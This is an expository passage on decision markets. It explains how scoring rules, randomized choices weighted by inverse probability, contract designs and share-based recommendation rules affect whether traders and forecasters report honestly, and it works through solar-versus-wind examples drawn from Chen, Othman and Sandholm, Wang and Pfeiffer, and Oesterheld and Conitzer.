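Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, trained simple learning programs to act as traders. A decision maker chooses one of two urns, hoping to pick a mostly red one. Two-thirds of the balls in a mostly red urn are red, compared with one-third in a mostly blue urn. Each program receives the current forecasts for both urns, draws a ball from one urn and revises the forecasts. The market pays traders according to the logarithmic score.

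With one program and the max rule, most runs ended in honest reports, even though lying would have earned more. In other runs, the program learned to understate how good the other urn was after drawing a red ball, so that the decision maker would choose the urn the program had drawn from. Lying would also have earned more after a blue ball, but no program learned to do it. A blue ball makes its own urn look worse, so the program has to understate the other urn by much more, and a lie too small to change the choice loses money. A program that learns by small adjustments is therefore unlikely to find the profitable lie. The honest runs are better evidence about this way of learning than about the incentives, and a more capable trader might well work out the lie in advance.

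Wang and Pfeiffer then had three programs trade in turn, each with its own ball. The first learned to overstate the chances of both urns, and the other two learned to correct the overstatement. The decision maker got accurate forecasts and chose about as well as under a decision rule with some randomness. But the first program earned much more than the others, while under the rule with randomness all three earned similar amounts. Overstating the chances of both urns makes sense when only forecasts for the chosen urn are scored. An urn is more likely to be chosen if the later traders draw red balls from it, so the chosen urn tends to be better than the first trader's information suggests.

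### Contracts without refunds

Refunds cause much of the trouble, so a designer might try to avoid them. In Hanson's 1996 scheme of paired contracts, which Othman and Sandholm call joint elicitation, one contract would pay $1 if the company builds wind, and another would pay $1 if it builds wind and makes a profit. The second contract's price divided by the first's would be the forecast probability of a profit if the company builds wind.

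The scheme lets people bet on the company's choice, which they can also influence. Suppose the two solar contracts trade at 90 and 60 cents, implying a 67% chance of a profit, and the two wind contracts trade at 10 and 4 cents, implying 40%. Just before the market closes, a trader buys equal numbers of both wind contracts until their prices reach 20 and 14 cents. This raises wind's implied chance of a profit to 70%, above solar's 67%, so the company builds wind. The trader paid at most 20 cents for each contract on the choice, which now pays $1, and at most 14 cents for each contract on a profit, so the trader comes out well ahead even if the wind farm is certain to fail.

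*A simple decision market model* (Grainger, Sun and colleagues, 2015) describes Othman and Sandholm's objection that a trader who knows exactly when the final round will take place can profit by buying any action. This trader needs no information about either plant, whereas a manipulator in a market with refunds must at least know that some price is wrong.

Another design has a single, unconditional contract that pays $1 if the company makes a profit, whichever plant it builds. People who own the contract want the company to choose well, but the company can't tell from a price of 60 cents which plant to build, because traders could be expecting it to build either solar or wind. It would still have to ask for advice, and some of the advisers might have bet against a profit. If solar has a 60% chance of making a profit and wind has a 20% chance, someone can sell the contract at 60 cents and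 then persuade the company to build wind, which makes the contract worth 20 cents.

Traders may also not trade at all. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that rational traders who start from the same beliefs will not bet against each other merely because they have different private information. An offer to buy at 60 cents suggests that the buyer knows something good, so the owner of the contract would rather keep it. Such traders have no reason to bet unless someone is willing to lose money to them. An automated market maker can take those losses, but its subsidy doesn't make the single price any more informative about which plant is better.

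### A claim that no randomness is needed

Grainger and colleagues nonetheless claim that a joint-elicitation market can always select the best action without randomness. In their model, each trader has some private information about every contract and must bid in every round. The price is the average bid. Under certain conditions on how information affects prices, traders can use the first round's prices to work out what the others know, so the second round's prices reflect all of the traders' information. The market then selects the action with the highest implied chance of success.

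It also pays out immediately rather than after the project's result is known, which could be useful for a mine or a public health programme that takes decades. The contract on the selected project pays $1, and its partner pays the implied chance of success, so a 70% chance pays 70 cents.

The crucial assumption is that traders always bid what they believe a contract is worth, so nobody bids to change the selection. Grainger and colleagues state that assuming rational, risk-neutral and myopic traders removes the problem of strategic play in the last round. They present this as the same assumption that researchers make about markets based on scoring rules, but "myopic" has a narrower meaning there. For Chen and colleagues, a myopic trader ignores how a forecast might affect their own later trades, but still considers how it affects the decision. The last trader in the solar and wind example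 lies despite being myopic in this sense.

The payment rule would also reward a trader who tried to change the selection. Contracts pay according to the market's own prices, so the project's actual result never costs a dishonest trader money. The trader who pushed wind to 70% would collect $1 on one contract and 70 cents on the other, even if the wind farm then failed. Grainger and colleagues compare their idealized traders to a model of gravity without air resistance, and leave strategic trading to later work. But other researchers turned to random decisions because of strategic trading, so the model does not show that a company can do without random decisions.

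### Reports that nobody else can see

A lender can choose applicants deterministically and still give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest if the forecasters report at the same time, without seeing each other's reports. York and colleagues propose this for small loans in developing countries, where neighbours often know who is likely to repay. Each forecaster reports every applicant's chance of repaying, and the lender takes a weighted average.

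If the lender has enough money for every good applicant, each loan is a separate decision. For this case, York and colleagues use a score that gives an honest recommender an expected payment of zero when their report is just favorable enough for the lender to make the loan, and a higher one when it is more favorable. This removes any reason to exaggerate a poor applicant's prospects to get them a loan. But the score fails when applicants compete for a limited number of loans. In one of their examples, three recommenders advise on two applicants and one loan. The second recommender can raise their expected pay from 0.07 to 0.17 by claiming that the first applicant is sure to default, so that the loan goes to the second applicant.

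One approach for limited funds adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, an auction method that charges participants for the loss their reports impose on others. In a lending example, a recommender with a weight of one third receives 1/3 if the borrower repays. If the recommender's report changes who gets the loan, the recommender also pays an amount equal to the resulting fall in the others' weighted forecasts.

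In the same example, the second recommender gives the first applicant a 40% chance of repaying and the second applicant an 85% chance. The other two recommenders give the first applicant 70% and 60%, and both give the second 40%. The averages are about 57% and 55%, so the first applicant should get the loan. With equal weights and no minimum chance of repayment, the second recommender expects to earn 0.133 by reporting honestly. The lie would earn an expected 0.283 from the second applicant's loan, minus a charge of 0.167, leaving 0.117. With the charge, each recommender does best when the loan goes to the applicant with the highest average, calculated with that recommender's true beliefs.

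Uncertainty about other people's reports makes honesty strictly better. Chen and colleagues' impossibility result requires honesty to be best whatever the final forecast is, including when a trader can see that an action has no chance of being chosen. To a recommender who can't see the other reports, any applicant might be close to getting the loan, so any misstatement could lead to a worse choice and a lower payment. York and colleagues prove this for lenders that require a minimum chance of repayment, provided that almost any combination of reports is possible and no recommender has too much weight.

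Because the reports are secret, recommenders can't learn from one another, as traders in a market can. The lender has to decide how much weight to give each recommender, perhaps based on their past accuracy. Lenders have also told York and colleagues that they worry about recommenders colluding to help their friends, which the paper leaves to future work.

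## Randomized decisions and scores divided by the chance of the action

Traders in a market can see one another's forecasts and still have a strict incentive to be honest, if the company gives up the max rule. Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that the company can achieve this by choosing its plant at random, with some chance for every plant, and dividing each payment by the probability it gave to the plant it built. They also proved that no decision market can be strictly proper without a random choice of this kind.

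### Why every plant needs a chance

Other people may trade afterwards, so a strictly proper market has to make honest reporting a trader's best strategy whatever the final table is.

Suppose one final table would lead the company to choose wind with probability zero. Ann and Ben, who disagree only about wind, both expect the market to end at that table. As with a single forecaster under the max rule, their disagreement then doesn't affect the expected pay from any report, so the same report is best for both. Strict properness fails because it would require each of them to do best only by reporting their own table, and their tables differ.

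One such final table is enough to fail the test, however unlikely it is. For example, a company fails if it would rule out wind only at a price of exactly zero.

### Dividing by the probability

Full support is also sufficient. Write R(a) for the probability with which the company takes action a, T for the trader's table, Q for the trader's beliefs and s for any ordinary strictly proper score. If the company takes action a and then sees outcome ω, it pays

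s(T_a, ω) / R(a),

where T_a is the row of the table for action a. The trader expects

Σ R(a) × s(T_a, Q_a) / R(a) = Σ s(T_a, Q_a),

summed over all the actions. The probabilities cancel, and the sum on the right is what the trader would expect if the company could build every plant and test every forecast. A trader who makes wind less likely also makes each wind payment larger, by exactly enough to compensate. Steering the choice therefore gains nothing, and the trader does best by reporting every row honestly. In a market, the company also subtracts the score of the previous table, divided by the same R(a), so the same cancellation applies to the trader's net gain.

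Statisticians call this method inverse-probability weighting. Chen and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know the assistant usually marks question A, they will neglect question B. Suppose the assistant marks A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, but multiplies the mark for A by 10/9 and the mark for B by 10. A student's expected total is then the same as if the assistant had marked both, so the student has no reason to neglect either.

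The company doesn't have to announce its probabilities in advance. It can choose them after seeing the final prices, as long as the traders trust it to give every action a probability above zero and to weight the payments accordingly.

### Solar and wind again

In the earlier example, the market put solar's chance of a profit at 2/3 and wind's at 2/5, while the last trader believed solar's chance was 1/3. Under the max rule, the trader earned nothing for honestly correcting the estimate for solar and 2/9 for also claiming that wind was sure to fail.

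Now suppose the company builds the plant with the higher final price with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The table compares refunds alone with refunds plus weighting. It includes a smaller lie, in which the trader cuts wind's price only to just below 1/3, enough to keep solar first.

| What the last trader does | Chance that the company builds solar | Expected gain without weighting | Expected gain with weighting |
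|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrects solar | 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.222 |
| Corrects solar and cuts wind to just below 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| Corrects solar and cuts wind to zero | 0.9 | 0.168 | −0.098 |

With weighting, the honest trader expects the full 2/9. The company probably won't build solar, but if it does, the trader wins or loses 6.67 instead of 0.67. Both lies now earn less than honesty, because the trader takes the full expected loss from moving the wind forecast away from the truth.

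If the trader is right and reports honestly, the company has a 39.3% chance of making a profit. That is slightly below the 40% it would get by always building wind, but well above the 33.3% it gets under the max rule when the trader lies.

Weighting also gives traders a reason to correct a false price. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the manipulator left the price of wind just above 0.80 when its true chance was 0.75, and under the max rule nobody could profit by correcting it. Under the quadratic score with weighting, a trader who corrects it expects to gain about 0.005, whichever plant then becomes the favourite. The gain is small because the price is off by only about 0.05.

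### Randomness without the right weights

The column without weighting shows why a small random chance isn't enough by itself. An honest trader is rewarded for the news about solar only one time in ten, and understating wind's prospects raises that to nine in ten. In this example the subtler lie earns more than honesty unless the company chooses almost at random, giving the second-placed plant a probability of at least 49%.

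Othman and Sandholm had left open how to score forecasts under random decision rules. Chen and Kash answered the question for a single forecaster, but warned that for markets "simply adding randomness is not a panacea". In their example, a company chooses which of two plants to build, with probabilities proportional to their reported chances of success. If the forecasts are 0.8 and 0.7, the company builds the first plant with probability 0.8/1.5, or about 53%. With a suitable score, a single forecaster who believes those numbers does best by reporting them.

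Suppose the same company uses the same score in a market. The prices are already 0.8 and 0.7, and the last trader agrees with them. The trader should do nothing, but expects to gain 0.005 by moving both prices to 0.75. This removes all the information about which plant is better. A second trader with the same beliefs would have no reason to move the prices from 0.75.

The score in this example divides by the wrong probability for a market, because it scores each table using the probabilities that table would have produced. The previous trader's score therefore still divides by 53% for the first plant, even though the last trader has lowered the actual probability to 50%. The actual probability and the one in the score no longer cancel, so the last trader gains by making the company slightly more likely to build the worse plant, which lowers the expected score of the table they replaced. The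 later theorem of Chen and colleagues is consistent with the warning, because it requires the company to weight every trader's score by the probabilities it actually used.

### The general formula

Dividing an ordinary score by R(a) is the simplest design, but there are others. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision rule and a scoring rule form a strictly proper pair exactly when the decision rule has full support and the score has the form

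S = G(T) − G′(T) : T + G′(T)(a, ω) / R(P, a),

where P is the final table and T is the table being scored. G is a strictly convex function of the whole table, and G′(T) is its slope, with one entry for each combination of action and outcome. The colon means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

This is the tangent-line formula for ordinary scores, applied to tables. The only new element is the division by R(P, a). A trader who believes Q expects G(T) + G′(T) : (Q − T), the height above Q of the flat surface that touches G at T. That height does not depend on the company's probabilities, and it is greatest when T equals Q. (The definition of a strictly proper pair requires expected scores not to depend on the probabilities. Chen and colleagues show that every strictly proper market has an equivalent scheme of this kind, with the same expected gain from every trade.)

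For example, let G be the sum of all the squared entries in the table. The payment is then

2T(a, ω) / R(P, a) − Σ T²,

where the last sum covers every row, including the rows for plants that the company didn't build. Take a single table with solar at 2/3 and wind at 2/5, and suppose the company builds wind with probability 0.1 and makes a profit. This formula pays about 6.9, while dividing the ordinary quadratic score by 0.1 pays 2.8. The two have the same expected value for every belief and every report, so a risk-neutral forecaster has no preference between them.

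A single forecaster can sometimes have a strict incentive to be honest even if the decision rule lacks full support. The condition is that the slope of G is zero for any action that the report rules out. The company that builds plants in proportion to their forecasts meets this condition. Its G is the sum of the squared chances of success, and the slope of p² is 2p, which is zero at p = 0, exactly where the company rules out the plant.

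The exception is narrow. Chen and colleagues prove that the tables which rule out an action must be "nowhere dense", so a tiny change to any of them can produce one that rules out nothing. They doubt that a decision maker could make much use of the exception. For example, a company can refuse to build a wind farm with a forecast of exactly zero, but it can't refuse every wind farm with a forecast below 5%.

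Frongillo and Kash later derived the single-forecaster formula from a more general theorem about truthful reporting. The theorem applies because a forecaster's expected pay is a weighted sum of the entries in the table they believe. Frongillo and Kash's version also covers cases where the company knows that only certain tables are possible, even if an average of two possible tables is not possible.

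### One trade at a time

These results show that a trader who considers only the current trade does best by reporting honestly. Weighting removes the incentive to lie to influence the decision, but a trader who plans to trade again may still gain by misleading others first, as in an ordinary prediction market.

Honest trades also don't guarantee that the final prices combine everything the traders know. Researchers have proved that prices in ordinary prediction markets combine this information under certain conditions, including in the long run when traders plan ahead. Chen and colleagues extend these results to decision markets in which information about one action is irrelevant to the others. In that case, a weighted market gives traders the same incentives as a separate prediction market for each action.

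That condition would often fail for an energy company's plants. Someone with inside knowledge of future electricity prices has information about both solar and wind, and so might choose trades in one market partly based on what they reveal in the other. Chen and colleagues leave open when prices combine all the information in such cases.

### Wrong choices and rare payments

The most obvious drawback is that the company sometimes builds a plant it expects to be worse. If there are ten possible plants and each of the nine that look worse has a 1% chance of being built, this happens 9% of the time. Whether it matters depends on how bad those plants are. If the best plant would earn $100 million and the worst would lose $1 billion, a 1% chance of building the worst one instead of the best lowers the company's expected profit by $11 million, which may be more than the forecasts are worth.

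Making bad choices rarer makes the payments more extreme. The trader who corrects solar from 2/3 to 1/3 wins or loses 2/3 before weighting, and expects to gain 2/9. If the company builds solar with probability ε, the payment becomes (2/3)/ε and its variance is

(2/3)²/ε − (2/9)².

At ε = 1% the variance is about 44.4, compared with 0.4 if the company were certain to build solar.

| Chance that the company builds solar | Win or loss if it does | Expected gain | Standard deviation |
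|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 6.67 | 0.22 | 2.10 |
| 1% | 66.67 | 0.22 | 6.66 |

If the chance of building solar is 1%, the trader gets nothing 99 times out of 100 and must deposit 300 times the expected gain. A trader would need about 900 independent trades of this kind before the standard deviation of the average gain fell to the size of the expected gain. If the company always built solar, eight trades would be enough.

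This makes the assumption of risk neutrality much more important than it is for weather forecasts. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the subtler lie lowers the trader's expected gain by only 0.009 but cuts its standard deviation from 2.10 to 0.79, because solar becomes the likely choice. Even a mildly risk-averse trader would prefer to lie. Paying in lottery tickets could in theory restore the incentive to be honest, but would also make that incentive weaker. If the company converts payments between −66.67 and 66.67 into chances of winning a fixed prize, the honest trade raises the trader's chance of winning by less than 0.2 percentage points.

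### The company's budget

The company's total payment to traders is the final score minus the opening score, divided by the probability with which it chose the plant it built. The expected total is no higher than it would be if the company tested every forecast and left the scores unweighted, but the largest possible total can be very high. Suppose both markets open at 50% under the quadratic score and end with solar at 2/3 and wind at 2/5. If those final prices are correct, the company expects to pay about 0.08. If it builds wind with probability 1% and wind makes a loss, it pays 18. Chen and colleagues prove that if an action's probability can come arbitrarily close to zero, the company's possible loss has no upper limit.

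They therefore propose a decision rule for a company with a fixed budget. For each plant, the company divides the largest payment it could owe before weighting by the budget, which gives the lowest probability it can afford. If these minimum probabilities add up to less than 1, it gives the remainder to the best plant. In the example, the largest unweighted payment is 0.18 for wind and about 0.28 for solar. With a budget of 10, the company can build wind with probability 1.8% and solar with probability 98.2%. With a budget of 1, it has to build wind with probability 18%. With a budget below about 0.46, the minimums add up to more than 1, so the company can't afford any choice of probabilities. Above that level, halving the chance of building the wrong plant requires twice the budget.

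The formula also requires a higher chance of building a plant when traders discover that it is terrible than when they find it slightly worse than expected. If traders cut wind from 50% to 1%, the company owes them more than if they had cut it to 40%. With a budget of 10, it then has to build the almost hopeless wind farm with probability 5% instead of 1.8%. The company can avoid much of this by opening each market close to the price it expects. If wind had opened at 5%, a final price of 1% would require a probability of only about 0.05%. The problem remains for plants that the company wrongly thought were good, which are the plants it most needs information about.

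### Whether traders will believe the promise

After the market closes, the company has its forecasts and no longer gains anything by choosing at random. Chen and colleagues describe a project manager who uses a market to choose between two developers. To reward the traders properly, the manager must be willing to hire the developer who is more likely to finish late. Chen and colleagues call this "simply not credible behavior" and expect that decision markets will need a more credible design before anyone uses them in practice.

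Even a small doubt that the energy company will follow the random draw can bring back the incentive to lie. Suppose the company promises to build the favourite with probability 0.9 and the other option with probability 0.1, and weights the payments accordingly, but the last trader suspects that it will ignore an unwelcome draw and build the favourite anyway. An honest correction of solar makes wind the favourite, so the trader gains from it only if the company keeps its promise to build solar one time in ten. The subtler lie makes solar the favourite and costs the trader very little. The lie has the higher expected gain if the trader thinks there is more than about a 3.5% chance that the company would ignore the draw.

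The promise to choose at random is hardest to keep when the stakes are highest. Wang (2023), in *Decision Markets Implementations*, considers a doctor who asks specialists about two treatments. Giving a patient the treatment that the specialists predict will work less well appears unethical, and Wang describes the need to commit to a random rule as a barrier to practical use. Clinical trials also assign treatments at random, but doctors usually justify this by saying that they don't know which treatment is better, whereas this doctor would already have learned that from the specialists' forecasts.

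A company could let an independent party make the random draw, but it would also have to give up the power to cancel the project afterwards. It could instead randomize only among options it finds acceptable, but it would then have no strictly proper way to elicit forecasts about the others.

### Contracts that pay more after an unlikely choice

Most people who use prediction markets trade contracts instead of submitting probabilities. In an ordinary prediction market the two methods are equivalent, because an automated market maker can set contract prices so that each trade has the same payoff as a change in the forecast. Weighting complicates this because a contract's value now depends on probabilities that the company may not choose until the market has closed. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) solves the problem with contracts whose payout depends on those probabilities.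 A contract on a profit from wind pays 1/R(wind) if the company builds wind and makes a profit, and nothing otherwise. If the company chose wind with probability 0.1, a winning contract pays $10.

Traders get no refunds, so one who buys wind contracts loses the whole purchase price if the company builds solar, but the larger payout makes up for this on average. Wang and Pfeiffer prove that a trader expects the same gain from moving prices in this way as from making the corresponding report in a market with weighted scores. They also show that, among contracts whose payout depends only on the action taken, only those paying 1/R have this property for every possible trade.

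The actual payments differ even though the expected ones are equal. In one of Wang and Pfeiffer's examples, adapted here to the energy company, the markets use the logarithmic score and open at 50%. A trader buys two contracts on a profit from solar, which raises solar's price to 88%, and one contract on a loss from wind, which lowers wind's implied chance of a profit to 27%. The contracts cost about 2.05 in total, which is the most the trader can lose. The table gives the largest losses when the company builds wind with a probability of 10% or 1%, and solar otherwise.

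| Method | Chance of wind | Trader's largest loss | Company's largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted scores | 10% | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Contracts | 10% | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| Weighted scores | 1% | 62 | 38 |
| Contracts | 1% | 2.1 | 97.9 |

Contracts suit traders because traders pay everything they could owe when they buy, so the company doesn't have to collect a deposit or any later payment. But the company takes on more risk.

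That risk has no fixed limit. Someone can buy a bundle containing one contract on a profit from wind and one on a loss. The bundle costs $1, leaves the forecast unchanged, and pays 1/R(wind) if the company builds wind, whatever the result. Buying a thousand bundles is therefore a bet only on the company's choice. It costs $1,000 and pays $10,000 if the company builds wind after giving it a 10% chance. With the paired contracts in Hanson's scheme, a trader could profit from such a bet by pushing the company towards wind. Here the payout shrinks as wind becomes more likely, so the expected gain is zero whatever the trader does to the prices. But the company must still be able to pay if it loses, and it can't know in advance how many bundles people will buy.

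Short selling moves the risk back to the traders. A trader can lower the forecast of a profit from wind by selling contracts on a profit instead of buying contracts on a loss. If traders only sell, the company pays them at the start and they may owe it money at the end, so the company knows its largest possible loss in advance. A trader can also reproduce the payments of the weighted-score market exactly by combining purchases and short sales.

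Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on the risk instead. Ordinary traders would only buy contracts, while insurers would only sell bundles, which don't affect the forecasts. With enough insurers, the company could bring its decision rule closer to the max rule and still know the most it could lose. At a fair price, the insurers would break even on average but have a small chance of owing a very large payout, so they would probably want a fee.

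## Paying for a recommendation with a share of the result

A company that is unwilling to build the worse plant one time in ten can instead ask the forecaster to name one plant and forecast only that plant's result. The company builds that plant and pays the forecaster after seeing the result. It never has to choose at random, because it no longer pays for forecasts about plants it won't build.

Chen and colleagues call a payment formula a recommendation rule if the forecaster always expects to earn the most by naming the action the company would choose with the forecaster's information. Their simplest example is a percentage of the profit. At 1%, a forecaster who expects solar to earn $6 million and wind $3 million expects to receive $60,000 for recommending solar and $30,000 for recommending wind. The forecaster therefore has a reason to recommend the better plant but no reason to report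 the $6 million estimate accurately, since the reported figure doesn't affect the payment.

### Preferences that a recommendation rule can serve

Not every decision maker can buy recommendations this way. Chen and colleagues start from the company's preferences, meaning its ranking of all the possible probability distributions over outcomes. They prove that, with at least two actions to choose from, a recommendation rule exists exactly when some convex function G gives the higher value to whichever of two distributions the company prefers. (G must also have a slope, or a substitute for one, everywhere.)

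Half of the proof reuses the tangent-line formula for ordinary scores. If the company builds its payments from G, the honest score for an action is the value of G at the forecaster's belief about it. The forecaster therefore names the action with the highest G, which is the one the company likes best. The forecaster needs to know only the payment formula, not the company's preferences.

The other half of the argument applies to any payment formula. The highest payment the forecaster can expect from an action is a convex function of their belief about it, because it is the maximum of a set of linear functions. If no convex function matches the company's ranking, there are two distributions such that the company prefers the second but the forecaster expects at least as much payment from the first. A forecaster who thinks one plant leads to the first distribution, and every other plant to the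 second, can then recommend the first plant without lowering their expected payment, even though it is worse for the company.

A hospital with one dose of a drug and two equally sick patients might prefer tossing a coin to picking one of them. Its preference curve, plotted against the first patient's chance of getting the drug, would then peak in the middle. A convex curve can't be higher in the middle than at both ends, so no payment formula gives a forecaster a strict reason to recommend the coin toss. When preferences are convex, a random mixture of two actions is never better than the better of the two, so the forecaster can always recommend a single action.

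Disliking risk is no obstacle. Suppose the company values a project at its average profit minus a tenth of the variance, with profits in millions of dollars. That is a convex function of the probabilities, and the tangent-line formula turns it into a payment in proportion to

x − (x − M)²/10,

where M is the average profit the forecaster reports and x is the actual profit. A project that is certain to earn 4 gives an honest forecaster 4. A project that earns either 10 or nothing, with equal chances, has an average profit of 5 and a variance of 25, so it gives an honest forecaster 2.5 on average. If the company pays 1% of these amounts, the forecaster expects $40,000 from the safe project and $25,000 from the risky one, and recommends the safe one, as the company would want.

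When G is strictly convex, the forecaster also has a strict incentive to forecast the whole distribution honestly. But decision makers are usually modeled as maximizing expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the values (utilities) they assign to the outcomes. That average is linear in the probabilities, so it meets the condition for a recommendation rule but is not strictly convex, as the condition for honest forecasts requires. Chen and colleagues left open which other preferences allow both.

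### Only the average can be rewarded

Oesterheld and Conitzer settled the question for decision makers who maximize expected utility. They start from the problem that a quadratic score gives an honest forecaster 1 for recommending an action that is sure to have a bad outcome, but only 1/m for recommending a better action with m equally likely outcomes.

However large the forecaster's share of the result, the forecaster will prefer the worse of two actions if they are close enough in value and the worse one's outcome is easier to predict. Suppose the company pays k times its utility plus the quadratic score. One action leads to ten equally likely outcomes with an average utility of 0.50, and another leads for certain to an outcome worth 0.49. The better action adds 0.01k to the forecaster's expected share but lowers the expected quadratic score by 0.9, so the forecaster recommends it only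 if k is more than 90. If the second action were worth 0.499, k would have to be more than 900.

The company may be willing to accept that. With k at 900, the forecaster never gains by recommending an action that is more than 0.001 worse than the best, and still has a strict incentive to report the full distribution honestly. But accuracy then accounts for so little of the pay that the forecaster has little reason to work on improving it.

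Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a scheme which always secures the best recommendation cannot strictly reward accuracy about anything except the expected utility of the recommended action. The first of the proof's two steps shows that an honest forecaster must expect the same pay for two actions with the same expected utility, just as the honest scores must be equal where a decision rule switches from one action to another.

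An example with three outcomes, worth 0, 0.5 and 1, shows the second step. A "narrow" forecast makes the middle outcome certain, a "wide" forecast gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each, and a "blended" forecast gives the three outcomes probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. All three forecasts have an average of 0.5, so by the first step an honest forecaster expects the same pay, V, whichever one they believe.

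A forecaster who believes the blended forecast and reports it has expected pay V. Because the blend is an equal mixture of the narrow and wide distributions, V is the average of what that report would earn if the narrow one were true and what it would earn if the wide one were true. Neither amount can exceed V, because an honest report would earn V in each case and a dishonest one must not earn more. Since the two amounts average to V, both must equal V. So a forecaster who is certain of the middle outcome loses nothing by reporting the blended forecast, and the company can't tell from the report how uncertain the result is.

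The theorem allows a few small exceptions. A company may fine a forecaster who calls an outcome impossible if that outcome then occurs, since an honest forecaster will never have to pay. Oesterheld and Conitzer also mention forecasters who care about accuracy only to break ties between equally good actions. A company can't create this preference with money, because a forecaster who values any extra payment for accuracy will give up a small enough part of the share to get it.

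The same reasoning restricts how pay may depend on the result. A company might offer a bonus if utility reaches 0.8, for example. A forecaster would then rather recommend an action with a 20% chance of a utility of 1 and an 80% chance of zero than one that is certain to give 0.7. To avoid rewarding or punishing risk, the payment has to be a straight-line function of the utility obtained, and it must never slope downward, or the forecaster would look for the worst action. Every scheme that works therefore has the form

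f(m) · y − g(m),

where m is the expected utility that the forecaster reports, y is the utility the company obtains, and f(m) is never negative. (The result leaves aside some extreme cases, such as an action that is certain to give the best possible outcome.)

### Buying shares at rising prices

Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret this formula as a sale. By reporting m, the forecaster buys f(m) shares in the project for a total price of g(m), and each share pays the company's utility y. A forecaster who owns any positive number of shares wants the best action, and the number they buy shows how much they think a share is worth.

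For this to work, each additional share must cost more than the last. In the simplest schedule, the price of the next small fraction of a share equals the number of shares already bought. A forecaster who expects a utility of 0.6 keeps buying until the price reaches 0.6, and so ends up with 0.6 shares. The price rose steadily from zero, so the average price was 0.3 and the total cost was 0.18. In general the forecaster who reports m buys m shares for m²/2, and receives

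m · y − m²/2.

Suppose one action has an expected utility of 0.6 and another has 0.3.

| Expected utility of the recommended action | Reported expected utility | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.180 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.135 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.135 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |

A forecaster earns the most by being honest about both the action and its value. One who reports 0.3 for the better action passes up shares that cost less than they are worth, and one who reports 0.9 buys shares that cost more than they are worth. If the forecaster reports m and the true expected utility is μ, the expected pay is μ²/2 − (m − μ)²/2. Finding a better action increases the first term, and misstating its value increases the amount subtracted.

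Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric score, which makes honesty profitable under the max rule, is twice this one. When success is worth 1 and failure 0, the formula pays m − m²/2 after a success and −m²/2 after a failure. Doubling these amounts gives their scores, 2m − m² and −m². The "bonus for success" in their score is therefore the payout on the forecaster's shares, and the squared term is the price the forecaster paid for them.

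With only two outcomes, the expected utility determines the whole distribution, since an expected utility of 0.6 can only mean a 60% chance of success. That is why Othman and Sandholm could get an honest probability distribution for the chosen action. With a third outcome, breaking even, worth 0.5, an expected utility of 0.6 could mean a 60% chance of a profit and a 40% chance of a loss, or a 20% chance of a profit and an 80% chance of breaking even. If a loss would bankrupt the company, the utility of a loss should reflect that, but the forecaster still has no incentive to report how likely a loss is.

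The company can set the price schedule in many ways. It might give the forecaster one share for free and offer a second at a fixed price of 0.5. The forecaster then buys the second share if they think the project is worth more than 0.5, which may be all the company needs to know to arrange its financing. The simplest schedule gives the weakest incentive to forecasters who expect very little from any action, because they buy almost no shares and so have almost no stake in which action the company takes. A free share strengthens their incentive by giving them a larger stake.

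The share price must not depend on which action the forecaster recommends, though. A single share could cost 0.4 for a solar plant worth 0.6 and 0.2 for a wind farm worth 0.55. The forecaster would then gain 0.2 from solar and 0.35 from wind, so it would recommend wind even though solar is worth more.

The zero point of the utility scale also matters. Suppose the company measures results as losses, so that the two actions have expected utilities of −0.3 and −0.6. If it pays m · y − m²/2, an honest forecaster expects to receive 0.045 from the first action and 0.18 from the second, so they recommend the one with the larger expected loss. A negative m is a negative number of shares, or a bet against the project. If the worst possible result is −1, the company can fix this by adding 1 to every utility. The expected payments become 0.245 and 0.08, and the forecaster recommends the action with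 the smaller expected loss.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also allow for information that the company will learn privately before it acts. Suppose it is waiting to hear about a loan, which the forecaster thinks it has a 50% chance of getting. The forecaster recommends solar if the loan comes through, with an expected utility of 0.8, and wind if it doesn't, with an expected utility of 0.4. The company sells one kind of share that pays only if it gets the loan and another that pays only if it doesn't. These are worth 0.4 and 0.2 to the forecaster, because each has only a 50% chance of paying anything. The company can also pay a quadratic score for the forecast about the loan. That doesn't distort the recommendation, because the recommendation doesn't affect whether the company gets the loan.

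A company that sells or gives away shares gives up part of its result. Economists call a fixed share a linear contract, and usually study it as a way to pay somebody whose work takes effort and is hard to observe. According to *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026), linear contracts are simple and hold up well when the payer is unsure about the distributions of results, but they can be far from the best contract for a particular case. In one example, the payer's expected utility is at most 3 under a linear contract and 3.5 under the best contract. In specially constructed cases, the ratio between the two has no upper limit.

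Someone who only names an action has no such costs, so in theory a thousandth of a share leads to the same recommendation as a tenth. The size of the share matters when the forecaster has to spend time or money to find out which action is best. With a thousandth of a share, the forecaster will pay for research only if it costs less than a thousandth of the expected improvement in the result.

### Several forecasters and no bets on failure

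Chen and colleagues described extending the recommendation method to several forecasters as an open challenge. The difficulty is that each forecaster may know something that changes what the others should recommend. One might have studied the solar site and another the price of turbines, so neither can identify the best plant alone.

Oesterheld and Conitzer give one scheme that handles this. Each forecaster reports their private information. They also report which action they would recommend, and what result they would expect, for every combination of things the others might know. The company combines the reports, takes the action that most forecasters would recommend given everyone's information, and sells each forecaster shares on the usual terms. Nobody gains by lying if the others are honest. But the reports could be enormous. If there were three other forecasters, and each might have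 learned any one of ten things, a forecaster would have to supply a thousand recommendations.

Other schemes face the same limits, even if they work differently. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the payments to a forecaster must follow the share formula if the other forecasters' information leaves open every belief that forecaster might hold. This condition is strong, since most experts could rule out some absurd beliefs, but it is met if each belief has even a tiny probability.

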